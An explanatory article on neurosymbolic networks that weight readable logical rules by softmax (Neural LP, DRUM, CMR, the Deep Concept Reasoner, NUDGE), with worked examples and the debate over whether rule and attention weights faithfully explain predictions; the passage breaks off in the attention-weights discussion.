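# Soft selection over logical rules in neural networks: do the rule weights explain the predictions?

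## How a network chooses softly among rules, and what a faithful explanation is

Soft selection over logical rules is a machine learning technique in which a neural network holds a set of readable if-then rules, gives each rule a weight, and computes its prediction from all of them in proportion to their weights, which sum to 1. The technique belongs to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks, trained on examples by adjusting numbers, with symbolic logic, which people can read. Much of its appeal is that the trained network comes with a list of weighted rules that appears to explain its reasoning. Researchers disagree about how far to trust that list. Some hold that it makes the network transparent, some that it only looks like an explanation, and others accept it as an explanation only where someone has established a formal link between the rules and the network.

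An if-then rule has a body, which lists its conditions, and a head, which states its conclusion. Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, work with rules over a knowledge base, a store of facts such as "New York is a city in the USA". One such rule is that if a company has an office in a city, and the city is in a country, then the company has an office in that country. Other systems classify one input at a time, such as a photograph, with rules whose conditions are built from concepts. A concept is a named, human-readable property, such as "red" or "round", that a network predicts from the pixels. A rule for apples might be "if red and round, then apple".

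In textbook logic, a condition is either true or false. A network is rarely certain about what a photograph shows, so these systems use truth degrees, numbers between 0 (false) and 1 (true). In the model from *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024), an output of 0.8 for "red" means an 80 per cent probability that the object is red. To evaluate a whole rule, the network has to combine the truth degrees of its conditions. A simple way to extend AND to these numbers is to multiply them, so if "red" is 0.8 and "round" is 0.9, "red and round" is 0.72. When every condition is exactly 0 or 1, the product agrees with ordinary AND. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) also interprets the product as the probability that both conditions hold, provided they are independent. Independence is doubtful for properties of fruit such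 as redness and roundness, so the product is best read as a convention.

### Why the choice is soft

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each adjustable number, training calculates the slope of the error, which is how the error would change if that number moved a little, and then moves the number in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network gives three rules the scores 1.79, 1.10 and 0 and applies only the rule with the highest score. If the second score rises to 1.11, the first rule still has the highest score, so the output doesn't change. The slope is therefore zero, and training gets no signal that the second rule might have done better. Choosing a single rule this way gives a zero slope almost everywhere and no slope at all where two scores tie for highest. According to Yang and colleagues, many earlier rule learners instead alternated between a discrete search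 over sets of rules and a numerical adjustment of the confidence in each rule.

Soft selection replaces the winner with a mixture. The softmax function turns any list of scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive shares that sum to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The scores 1.79, 1.10 and 0 become the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These shares are the rule weights. If tᵢ is the degree to which rule i holds for the input, the output is the weighted sum

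y = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ

and each score now has a slope, equal to wᵢ(tᵢ − y). Raising a rule's score raises the output if the rule holds to a higher degree than the current mixture, and lowers it otherwise. The slope with respect to the truth degree tᵢ is just wᵢ, so a rule with a weight near 0 gets almost no training signal to improve its own conditions.

To compute the mixture, the network must evaluate every rule instead of one. The output y equals the average result of drawing a rule at random with probabilities w₁, …, wₙ and applying it, but the network does not actually draw, or "choose", a rule in this way. Debot and colleagues show a draw in the diagram of their model, but note that they do so only for clarity, since the model computes the probabilities exactly.

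The form of AND also affects training. Besides the product, fuzzy logic (the branch of logic that deals in degrees of truth) offers the Gödel version, which takes the smallest truth degree, and the Łukasiewicz version, which for two conditions takes their sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. For truth degrees of 0.8 and 0.9, the Gödel version gives 0.8 and the Łukasiewicz version gives 0.7. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) compares how the three versions pass gradients back. Under the product, one condition near 0 nearly cuts off the gradient to the others. The Gödel version sends a gradient only to the weakest condition. The Łukasiewicz version sends one to every condition, but only while the truth degrees of n conditions sum to more than n − 1. The product's problem gets worse in long rules, since ten conditions at 0.9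 each yield only 0.35. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, report that networks built from such products have gradients that shrink exponentially, and that some designs use logarithms to turn the multiplications into additions.

### Where the weights sit

Networks that present weighted rules differ in what the weights apply to, so evidence about one design does not necessarily hold for another.

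Some networks put weights on the parts of a rule. Neural LP, the system of Yang and colleagues, builds a rule as a chain of relations and uses softmax at each step to spread a total weight of 1 over all the relations in the knowledge base. It then computes the rule's confidence from the weights of its parts, in the simplest case by multiplying them. For example, if the first step gives 0.7 to "has an office in" and 0.3 to "was founded in", and the second gives 0.6 to "lies in the country" and 0.4 to "lies near the country", the four possible rules have confidences of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. With 100 relations and two steps, 200 weights cover 10,000 rules. However, the network cannot set each rule's confidence separately, because changing the weight of a part affects every rule that contains it. The parts can also be logic gates, as in the networks Ji and colleagues describe, which learn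 a softmax distribution over the 16 possible gates with two inputs.

A selector, by contrast, weights whole rules and computes new weights for each input. In the design of Debot and colleagues, the rules are learned during training and stored in a rulebook, a list that anyone can read afterwards and that stays the same for every input. Each rule assigns every concept one of three roles: it must be present, it must be absent, or it is irrelevant. The selector is an ordinary neural network that takes the raw input and outputs the rule weights. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the design to concepts, so that the model also selects a rule to predict each concept from other concepts.

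Other models keep both the rules and the weights fixed and let each rule add or subtract points. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that sorts genuine from forged banknotes by features of their images. Every note starts with 1.46 points. If the feature "variance" exceeds 0.295, the note loses 4.58, which leaves −3.12. The logistic function converts these scores into probabilities, 0.81 before the loss and 0.04 after it. The rule weights are signed and need not sum to 1, so this is not strictly soft selection, though the claim to readability is the same. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (2023) presents a neural version in which layers of logical units learn the rules and a final linear layer weights them.

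### Weight and contribution

A photograph shows a green apple with its stem. The network's list has three rules for "apple", and each of their conditions is clearly true or false for this photograph.

| Rule for "apple" | Rule weight | Truth degree | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and round | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Green and round | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Round and has a stem | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Output | | | 0.4 |

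A rule's contribution is its weight times the degree to which it holds. The rule with the largest weight, "red and round", does not hold for this photograph, so it adds nothing to the output. The output of 0.4 comes entirely from the two rules with smaller weights. The formula allows a rule to have a large weight even when it does not hold.

The red rule contributes zero but still affects the output, because it takes up 0.6 of the total weight. If we delete it and rescale the other two weights to sum to 1, the output rises from 0.4 to 1. The slope of the output is −0.24 with respect to the red rule's score, 0.18 for the green rule and 0.06 for the stem rule, so the output is most sensitive to the red rule's score and falls as that score rises. Signed weights are simpler to interpret, because a rule that does not hold adds no points and removing it does not change the output for that input.

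The top rule can also give a different classification from the mixture. In the table, the top rule gives 0 and the mixture gives 0.4, but both mean "not an apple" if the threshold for "apple" is an output above 0.5. With weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, the output becomes 0.55, so the network classifies the object as an apple even though its highest-weighted rule still gives 0. When truth degrees are exactly 0 or 1 and the threshold is 0.5, such a disagreement requires a top weight of at most one half. With intermediate truth degrees, it can also occur when the top weight is higher. If the red rule held to degree 0.4 in the original table, it would give "not an apple" by itself, but the output would be 0.64.

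### Faithful, plausible, sound and complete

Whether the table explains the prediction depends on what an explanation has to do. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that earlier work often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If that explanation is convincing but misrepresents the model's reasoning, it may be worse than no explanation.

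Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, which by design reveal nothing about how the system works. Readable rules can mislead people in the same way. "Red and round, therefore apple" is persuasive because it is true of apples, regardless of how the network used the rule.

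A stricter standard from logic applies after rule extraction, which turns trained weights into a list of ordinary if-then rules, typically by keeping each rule whose confidence exceeds a cut-off and then discarding the numbers. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) compares the conclusions of such a list with the network's predictions. The list is faithful if it is both sound and complete. It is sound if, on every possible dataset, the network predicts everything the rules derive, and complete if, on every possible dataset, the rules derive everything the network predicts.

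*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the terms with a medical model. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts flu for Alice. An incomplete list of rules may contain none that derives this diagnosis, leaving it unexplained. A list with the rule "diagnose whatever the symptom indicates" is unsound, because it derives both flu and tuberculosis, and the model did not predict tuberculosis. A rule that requires both an indicative symptom and contact with a patient who has the disease derives only flu.

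The apple rules show that whether a list of rules is faithful can depend on the threshold. Suppose the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the same for all inputs and every condition is either true or false. If the network classifies an object as an apple when its output is above 0.5, the single rule "red and round" is a faithful list, because the output is at least 0.6 when the rule holds and at most 0.4 when it fails. If the threshold is lowered to 0.35, the same list is incomplete, because the green apple with a stem now passes at 0.4. Listing all three rules makes the list complete but unsound, since a green, round object without a stem satisfies a listed rule but scores only 0.3. The faithful list consists of "red and round" and "green and round and has a stem", the second of which is not one of the network's own rules.

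The logical standard differs slightly from Jacovi and Goldberg's because soundness and completeness compare answers, while their standard concerns the process behind those answers. At a threshold of 0.5, "red and round" gives all the right answers, although the network also evaluates two other rules each time. To infer the same reasoning from the same answers, one must also assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identify in much of the literature.

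Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will depart from it somewhere. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. One common measure is fidelity, the share of a model's decisions that an explanation reproduces. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it in *J-Miner* to evaluate scorecards with signed weights that they fit to trained language-model classifiers. With 16 variables, the scorecards matched 88.8 per cent of the classifiers' decisions on average across six tasks. Those scorecards imitate a classifier from outside, whereas in soft selection the rules are part of the network's computation. This gives a better reason to hope for an exact explanation, though Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" models must pass the same tests as any other.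 The remaining question is when a list of rules and weights describes what the network computed.

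## The case that readable rules make the model transparent

Most people who build these networks hold that the rules describe the computation, because the network predicts by running them. They contrast this with a post-hoc explanation, which a second program produces after an opaque model has given its answer. LIME, a widely used program of this kind, fits a simple linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around one input. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) restates the standard objection, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made in 2019, that such explanations are always approximations and may misrepresent how the model reaches its answer. On this view, people should use models they can interpret directly for high-stakes decisions.

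The builders of rule networks say the rules explain the predictions without a second model. How well the rules do this depends on how each network computes its output from them.

### Following chains of relations

In a knowledge base, facts link entities, such as companies and cities, through relations, such as "has an office in". In Neural LP, Yang and colleagues represent each relation as a matrix, a square table with one row and one column per entity. An entry is 1 where the relation holds and 0 elsewhere. To answer a question about a company, the system starts with a list that has a 1 for the company and a 0 for every other entity. Multiplying this list by the matrix for "has an office in" gives a new list with a 1 for each city where the company has an office. Multiplying that list by the matrix for "lies in the country" gives a positive number for each country that contains one of those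 cities. The two multiplications together apply the rule that a company has an office in a country if it has an office in one of that country's cities.

Neural LP does not give each rule an adjustable confidence of its own but mixes all the relations at each step. Let Mₖ be the matrix for relation k, aₖ its weight at the first step, bₖ its weight at the second, and v the starting list. A two-step model then computes

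(b₁M₁ + b₂M₂ + …)(a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + …)v

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every rule with two relations, and the coefficient of each term is the confidence of that rule.

The weights come from a recurrent network, which works through a sequence step by step and carries information forward. Its input is the relation in question, here "has an office in the country", and at each step it outputs a softmax over all relations. Machine learning researchers call such weights attention. The network does not receive the company's name, so the weights are the same for every company, and one list of rules covers every question about that relation.

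Suppose a company called Acme has an office in Annecy, and its founders started it in Geneva. Annecy lies in France and near Switzerland, while Geneva lies in Switzerland and near France. At the first step, Neural LP gives a weight of 0.7 to "has an office in" and 0.3 to "was founded in", which puts 0.7 on Annecy and 0.3 on Geneva. At the second step, it gives 0.6 to "lies in the country" and 0.4 to "lies near the country". France receives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 through Annecy and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 through Geneva, a total of 0.54. Switzerland receives 0.28 through Annecy and 0.18 through Geneva, a total of 0.46. Neural LP therefore ranks France first, and anyone can see how much each of the two rules contributed to its score.

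Matrix multiplication counts paths, so the scores are not probabilities and serve only to rank the answers. If Acme opens a second office in Paris, the rule "has an office in a city that lies in the country" counts twice for France, and France's score rises to 0.96. A third office in Lyon would raise it to 1.38.

Rules vary in length, and Neural LP handles this with a second set of attention weights. Each step starts from a weighted average of all earlier results, including the original list, and the final answer is a weighted average of the results of all steps. If most of the final weight is on the result of the first step, the model mostly uses rules with one relation. To list the learned rules, Yang and colleagues follow every route through this computation and multiply the weights along it to get a confidence for each rule. They then divide each confidence by the largest one for the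 relation being predicted, so the top rule scores 1.

On Freebase, a large public knowledge base, Neural LP's top rule for where a person married was that the place lies in the country of the person's nationality. Another rule, which gives the country itself as the answer, scored 0.35, and a third, which requires the place to lie within somewhere the person has lived, scored 0.24. None of these rules is certain, and Yang and colleagues did not intend them to be. They note that in several earlier systems the soft weights approximate choosing a single operation. Neural LP instead learns a distribution over rules and uses the softmax weights in prediction as well as training, so the weighted list of rules is the model they meant to train.

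Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, kept the relation matrices but added up several such models. With L sub-models, T steps and relations numbered from 1 to R, the system computes

Ω = Σⱼ Πᵢ (Σₖ aⱼᵢₖ Aₖ), with j from 1 to L, i from 1 to T and k from 0 to R

Here Aₖ is the matrix for relation k, and aⱼᵢₖ is the weight that sub-model j gives it at step i. Each sub-model takes a weighted sum of the relation matrices at each step and multiplies these sums (Π denotes a product). The system then adds the sub-models' results. Relation 0 is an artificial relation that links every entity to itself. If a sub-model gives its weight to relation 0 at some step, that step changes nothing, so a model with three steps can also learn rules with one or two relations.

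We get a rule's confidence by multiplying out the formula. For each sub-model, we multiply the weights it gives to the rule's relations, one per step, and then we add the products across the sub-models. For example, a model of the relation "uncle" might have two sub-models and two steps. The first sub-model gives 0.9 to "parent" and 0.1 to "aunt" at the first step, then 0.8 to "brother" and 0.2 to "husband" at the second. The second sub-model gives 0.1 to "parent" and 0.9 to "aunt", then 0.2 to "brother" and 0.8 to "husband".

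| Rule for "uncle" | Sub-model 1 | Sub-model 2 | Rule confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother of a parent | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Husband of an aunt | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Husband of a parent | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Brother of an aunt | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The two correct rules get much higher confidence than the other two, which each combine half of one correct rule with half of the other. The husband of a parent, for example, is usually one's father or stepfather. If each sub-model gave all its weight to one relation per step, the mixed rules would get a confidence of 0. A single product of mixtures cannot keep both correct rules without also giving confidence to the mixed ones. This is Sadeghian and colleagues' main criticism of Neural LP.

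With enough sub-models, the formula can provably represent any set of rules with any confidences, and nothing else. The proof assigns one sub-model to each rule, puts all its weight on the relations of that rule, and fills the unused steps with relation 0. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The proof also needs as many sub-models as rules. The experiments used at most four sub-models, and relations in real knowledge bases often have more than four useful rules.

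Like Neural LP, DRUM uses recurrent networks to set the weights, but it runs them over the steps in both directions because the order of relations matters. In a family tree, "is the wife of" can never follow "is the father of", since the person in the middle would have to be both a father and a wife. All target relations share the same recurrent networks, so what the system learns about "uncle" can help it with "nephew".

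Of the rule learners that Sadeghian and colleagues consider able to handle large knowledge bases, they count only Neural LP and DRUM as fully interpretable. They exclude the others for also using entity embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers with no readable meaning. In DRUM and Neural LP, an entity affects the answer only through its recorded facts. *SoftReason* (AbdAlmageed, 2026) applies similar weighted mixtures of relations to facts that a network infers from images. If all the weight at each step falls on one relation, the computation becomes an ordinary chain rule.

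### Writing or selecting rules about concepts

A short list of concepts loses much of what an image shows, so many concept-based networks also give each concept an embedding, which is a list of numbers. For example, a network may represent "yellow" by a truth degree of 0.9 and an embedding that begins 2.3, 0.3, −3.5. The embedding improves accuracy, but nobody can say what its individual numbers mean, so a rule about them would be unreadable.

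The Deep Concept Reasoner, introduced in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023), uses the concepts' embeddings to compose a new rule for every input. For each class, such as "banana", one small network takes a concept's embedding and outputs its role, which is 1 if the concept should appear as it is and 0 if it should be negated. A second network outputs the concept's relevance, which is 1 if the rule should include the concept and 0 if not. The reasoner then joins the relevant concepts with AND and evaluates the resulting rule on the truth degrees.

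In the example that Barbiero and colleagues give, the object is soft, yellow and not round.

| Concept | Truth degree | Role | Relevance | Value in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Round | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Softness has a relevance of 0, so it receives the value 1, which has no effect on an AND. "Round" has role 0, so the rule requires the object not to be round. The rule also requires the object to be yellow. The reasoner's rule is therefore "not round and yellow". The object meets both conditions, so the output for "banana" is 1.

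During training, the roles and relevances can take any value between 0 and 1. The experiments use the Gödel version of AND, which takes the smallest value, and a matching OR, which takes the largest. For a concept with truth degree c and role φ, the degree to which the two agree is

ℓ = min(max(1 − φ, c), max(1 − c, φ))

If ψ is the relevance, each concept's value in the rule is max(1 − ψ, ℓ), and the output is the smallest of these values. Suppose "round" has a truth degree of 0.1, a role of 0.2 and a relevance of 0.9. A clean negation would give 0.9, but the formula gives 0.8 because the role is 0.2 rather than 0. The output can thus depend on how close the roles and relevances are to 0 or 1, as well as on the concepts' truth degrees. The difference disappears when the roles and relevances reach 0 or 1.

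To keep the rules short, the relevance network compares each concept's score with the average over all concepts. A user can shift this point of comparison to get longer or shorter rules. *CLMN* (2025) applies the same pair of networks to concepts in text, but warns that a classifier based on the rules alone will perform badly because it does not fully use the text's other features.

The Deep Concept Reasoner generates its rule only after receiving an input, so nobody can read all its rules in advance. Barbiero and colleagues partly address this by collecting the rules for the training data, rounding them, and joining them with OR into one formula per class. They acknowledge that this formula may not match the model's exact reasoning.

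In the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), Debot and colleagues instead have a selector weight the rules of a fixed rulebook. A concept encoder predicts the truth degree of each concept from the raw input. Each rule starts as an embedding, which small networks decode into probabilities for each concept's role: positive, negative or irrelevant. After training, only the most likely role remains, so that each embedding stands for exactly one rule. To classify an input, CMR computes

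p = w₁ · (f₁₁ × f₁₂ × …) + w₂ · (f₂₁ × f₂₂ × …) + …

Here wⱼ is the weight of rule j, and fⱼᵢ is the value of concept i in that rule. The value is the concept's truth degree if its role is positive, 1 minus the truth degree if the role is negative, and 1 if the role is irrelevant.

Suppose the encoder receives a photograph of a green apple and outputs 0.1 for "red", 0.9 for "green" and 0.9 for "round". One rule requires red and round and ignores green, so its value is 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Another requires green and round and forbids red, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If the selector gives the first rule a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 0.8, the output is 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.729, or about 0.60.

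Training for accuracy alone does not necessarily produce sensible rules, because a selector with suitable rules to choose from can produce any answer by itself. Debot and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that favours prototypes, meaning rules that resemble the examples they apply to. The term applies only to positive examples, such as photographs of apples. It scores each concept 1 if the rule's requirement matches the photograph, 0 if it contradicts the photograph, and 0.5 if the rule treats the concept as irrelevant, then multiplies the scores. A rule used only for red apples scores highest if it requires "red". If the rule is also used for green apples, requiring either colour would give some apples a score of 0, so the rule scores highest if it treats both colours as irrelevant.

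*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* gives each concept its own rulebook, so "red" could depend on "ripe" while "ripe" depends on "red". To prevent such circular dependencies, the model learns a priority for each concept and adjusts the rules to follow it.

### Choosing actions and predicting events

Rules can also determine actions. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) presents NUDGE, a system for game-playing agents. In their game GetOut, a figure must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. NUDGE converts each frame of the game into facts with truth degrees, such as "the enemy is close", and then applies rules whose conclusions are actions.

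NUDGE finds candidate rules with the help of an ordinary neural network that already plays well. The search starts with very simple rules and adds one condition at a time. It scores each new rule by how closely the rule's recommended actions match the network's, and keeps the best ones. The score also corrects for how often a rule's conditions hold, since a rule with few conditions would otherwise score well just by applying almost everywhere. NUDGE then learns the rule weights by playing. It has a fixed number of slots, each with its own softmax over all the candidates, and training raises the weights of rules whose actions lead to better results than expected. For GetOut, the paper shows five slots and ten candidates.

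At each moment of play, NUDGE multiplies the truth degrees of each rule's conditions and weights the result. Several rules can lead to the same action for different reasons, such as going right to reach the key or to reach the door. NUDGE combines the results of these rules with a smooth version of the maximum, then uses a softmax to turn the action scores into probabilities.

The learned rule "jump if the enemy is close" has a weight of 0.574. If the enemy is close to degree 0.9, the rule contributes about 0.52 to jumping. The rule "go left if you have no key and the key is to the left" has a weight of 0.315, so it contributes at most 0.315 to going left. When both situations arise together, these two rules favour jumping rather than fetching the key.

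RULES, the network in *What Comes Next and Why* (Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken, 2026), predicts the next event in a sequence. One example rule predicts that a customer who bought a computer case between 1 and 43 days ago and a processor between 2 and 21 days ago is likely to buy a motherboard or a power supply next. While the network is training, the conditions in its rules hold to a degree, and the choice of event and time window is soft. A training parameter called the temperature then falls towards 0, which pushes each condition towards a plain yes or no, so that by the end a rule either applies or does not. Each rule that applies adds a signed weight to the total for each possible next event, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

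Not all behaviour follows rules, so Bauerschmidt and colleagues freeze the finished rules and train a second, ordinary network to correct them. The combined model is called RUNES. The corrections are added to the points from the rules, so a user can see how much of a prediction comes from the rules and how much from the second network. If the rules give "motherboard" 2 points and the second network takes away 0.5, the user can see the size of the correction, though not the reason for it.

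### Reading, recovering and editing the rules

The most immediate benefit of readable rules is that people can inspect them. CMR uses the same rulebook for every input, so Debot and colleagues argue that someone who has read it knows every rule the model could apply, and can check those rules with formal methods before anyone uses the model. When a system has thousands of possible rules, people have to shorten the list, and the shortened list may no longer give the same answers as the network.

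Reading the rules can reveal apparent mistakes. Delfosse and colleagues also trained NUDGE on 3Fishes, a game in which the agent should eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one. Their published list includes a rule called "up to eat", with a weight of 0.601, whose conditions require the other fish to be bigger than the agent. The researchers named the rules, so the fault may lie in the label, the rule or the printed list. A reader can still spot the contradiction in seconds, which nobody could do by reading the weights of an ordinary network.

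Reading the rules can also help to locate mistakes. Barbiero and colleagues examined the Deep Concept Reasoner's errors on two artificial tasks with known rules. In one, the correct class is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds, and 0 otherwise. The model predicted 0 for an example in which neither condition held. Its rule was correct, but the example was mislabelled in the dataset. On the other task, the rules showed that the model had predicted the concepts incorrectly. An accuracy figure would have counted all these cases as the same kind of error.

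Several groups have tested whether training finds rules that people already know to be correct. Debot and colleagues tested CMR on two tasks with images of handwritten digits. In one, the model adds two digits. In the other, it classifies a coloured digit as even or odd, for which the colour is irrelevant. In every run, CMR found all the correct rules for both tasks, and on the second it made the colour concepts irrelevant. The training data included labels for the concepts, so CMR had to learn only how the digits combine, not what a digit is.

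Barbiero and colleagues tested the Deep Concept Reasoner on a harder version of the addition task, without labels for the individual digits. It still learned, for example, that a sum of 17 requires a 9 and an 8 in either order. It gave the right sum for 97.4 per cent of the pairs, while four systems that had the rules of addition from the start scored between 97.2 and 98.0 per cent.

*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) went further with relations. Its system uses a softmax to choose whether to include, negate or leave out each possible condition, much like the three roles in CMR. For AND, it takes a weighted average of the truth degrees that gives most of the weight to the smallest, so the value of a long rule does not shrink towards 0 as it does when the degrees are multiplied. When defining "grandparent" from "mother" and "father", the system found all four combinations, such as the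 mother of a father. Its rules scored full marks on each of ten classic problems of this kind, while Neural LP's did so on three. On artificial data with some labels deliberately flipped, it recovered 9 of the 14 correct rules.

These tasks favour rule learning because each has a short exact solution that the model's concepts or relations can express. Restaurant reviews have no such solution, so Debot and colleagues could only judge that the rules looked meaningful. One rule, for instance, classifies a review as negative if it does not praise the food, the ambience or the noise level. Even a perfect match with the known rules shows only that the list is true of digits or grandparents. To learn about the network from the list, one must also know that the network reaches its answers through it, which is why the builders put so much emphasis on executing the rules.

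If the network does work through its rules, people should be able to change its behaviour by editing them. Debot and colleagues tried this during training. They gave CMR a rulebook too small to hold all the correct rules for adding two digits, and the model learned some incorrect ones. Halfway through, they added correct rules by hand, such as "the sum is 8 if the first digit is 3 and the second is 5". In every run, CMR learned to use the new rules where they gave the right answer. Its own rules also became correct, and came to include "the sum is 8 if both digits are 4". Presumably the added rules handled some of the cases, which left the other rules free to specialise.

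Users can also rule out a positive role for a concept, so that it never counts in favour of a decision, or make it irrelevant altogether. Debot and colleagues suggest this as a way to remove bias. These constraints control what the rules may mention, but the selector still receives the whole input.

After training NUDGE, Delfosse and colleagues changed the game 3Fishes so that the agent should eat green fish and avoid red ones, regardless of size. They replaced the size condition in NUDGE's rules with a colour condition, without retraining anything. NUDGE then scored 3.26 on average, compared with −0.37 for an ordinary neural player and −0.64 for random play. Only NUDGE had received the new information, so the comparison does not show that it adapts better by itself. But a person could change one word in the rules and get the behaviour that the new word describes, which would be hard to explain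 if the rules only described the agent's decisions.

In a second test, Delfosse and colleagues left the rules unedited and moved the agents to a larger version of GetOut with five enemies. Their rule-based agent scored 3.60, while the neural player scored −20.88, little better than random play. Yang and colleagues had found a similar advantage in knowledge bases when they tested Neural LP on questions about entities that did not occur in the training questions. TransE, which learns an embedding for each entity, ranked the correct answer in its top ten in less than 1 per cent of cases on each of three datasets. Neural LP did so in 94, 73 and 28 per cent of cases. A rule about companies, cities and countries applies to a new company as soon as the knowledge base contains facts about it. Sadeghian and colleagues suggest that experts could also add their own rules where data are scarce, but their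 experiments cover only learned rules.

### The rule as a cause of the output

The builders' central argument is that the rules show how the model reaches its predictions. Barbiero and colleagues write that the Deep Concept Reasoner obtains its predictions by executing its rules, and that the rules therefore represent the model's behaviour transparently. *A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations* (2026) makes the same claim for a system that recommends products. According to the paper, people can read the rules directly from the rounded weights and follow every step from a customer's past choices to a recommendation, "without post-hoc approximation".

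Unlike a post-hoc explanation, a rule is part of the model's computation, so editing it can change the prediction. Deleting or rewriting an explanation from LIME leaves the opaque model's prediction unchanged. In the example of the green apple, the output is about 0.60. If we edit the second rule so that it no longer forbids red, its value rises from 0.729 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The selector computes its weights from the photograph alone, so they stay at 0.2 and 0.8, and the new output is 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.67. We can calculate this change by hand before running the edited network.

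The same holds for the other systems, with small differences. In the Acme example, removing the rule "founded in a city near the country" lowers France's score by exactly 0.12. Neural LP has no separate weight for that rule, so one would have to multiply out the brackets and then subtract the rule's term. In RULES, deleting a rule removes its points from every prediction to which it applied. All this is so whether or not the rule is true or sensible. A bad rule in the list therefore causes bad predictions, which the builders consider an advantage because people can find the rule and correct it.

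The argument is strongest for Neural LP and DRUM, where the weights depend only on the relation in question, so the rules and their confidences account for the whole step from the recorded facts to the ranking. In the Deep Concept Reasoner and CMR, an ordinary neural network first processes each input, either to write the rule or to weight the rules in the rulebook. Debot and colleagues accept that the interpretability of their selector "fully depends on the interpretability of the learned rules", and they rely on the prototype term to keep this from being a problem. They argue that if the selector gives nearly all its weight to a rule that matches the visible concepts, a person can see from the rule itself why the selector gave it that weight.

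## The case that the weights only look like an explanation, and the demand for proof

Sceptics object that a weight can look like the reason for a prediction even if the network would have given the same answer with quite different weights. The objection comes from research on language models, where the weights apply to words instead of rules. Both kinds of weight come from a softmax, so if the weights on words mislead people, the weights on rules may too.

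### The dispute over attention weights

In these classifiers, a neural network turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of numbers. Softmax gives each vector a weight, and the classifier computes its prediction from the weighted sum of the vectors. Researchers often published texts with the heavily weighted words highlighted, as if those words were the reason for the prediction.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if that reading were right, words with large weights should also matter by other measures of importance, and moving the weights to other words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested both claims on film reviews, news articles, hospital records and question answering. Their main classifier was a recurrent network that reads each text in both directions.

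They measured a word's importance by the slope of the output with respect to that word, with the weights held fixed, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They then compared each ranking of words with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The averages for the different tasks and classes ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for slopes and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletions. In a simpler network, where each vector depends only on its own word, the averages for slopes were higher, between 0.48 and 0.84.

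To test whether the weights affected the prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled them among the words of each text 100 times. In one negative film review, the median change in the output was 0.006. They also searched, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights that have no word in common. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. The original weights for the film review emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with either set. Jain and Wallace concluded that it is misleading to highlight "waste" as the word responsible.

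There were exceptions. When the classifier detected diabetes in a patient's records, moving the weights did change the output, probably because a few words in such records are strong evidence of the disease.

The classifier's total score is a weighted average of the scores that the individual vectors would get, so the weights matter little when those scores are similar. A recurrent network carries information from word to word, so every vector in a negative review may already reflect that the review is negative. If three vectors have scores of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7, any weights give a total between −4.7 and −4.5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 0.01 that the review is positive.

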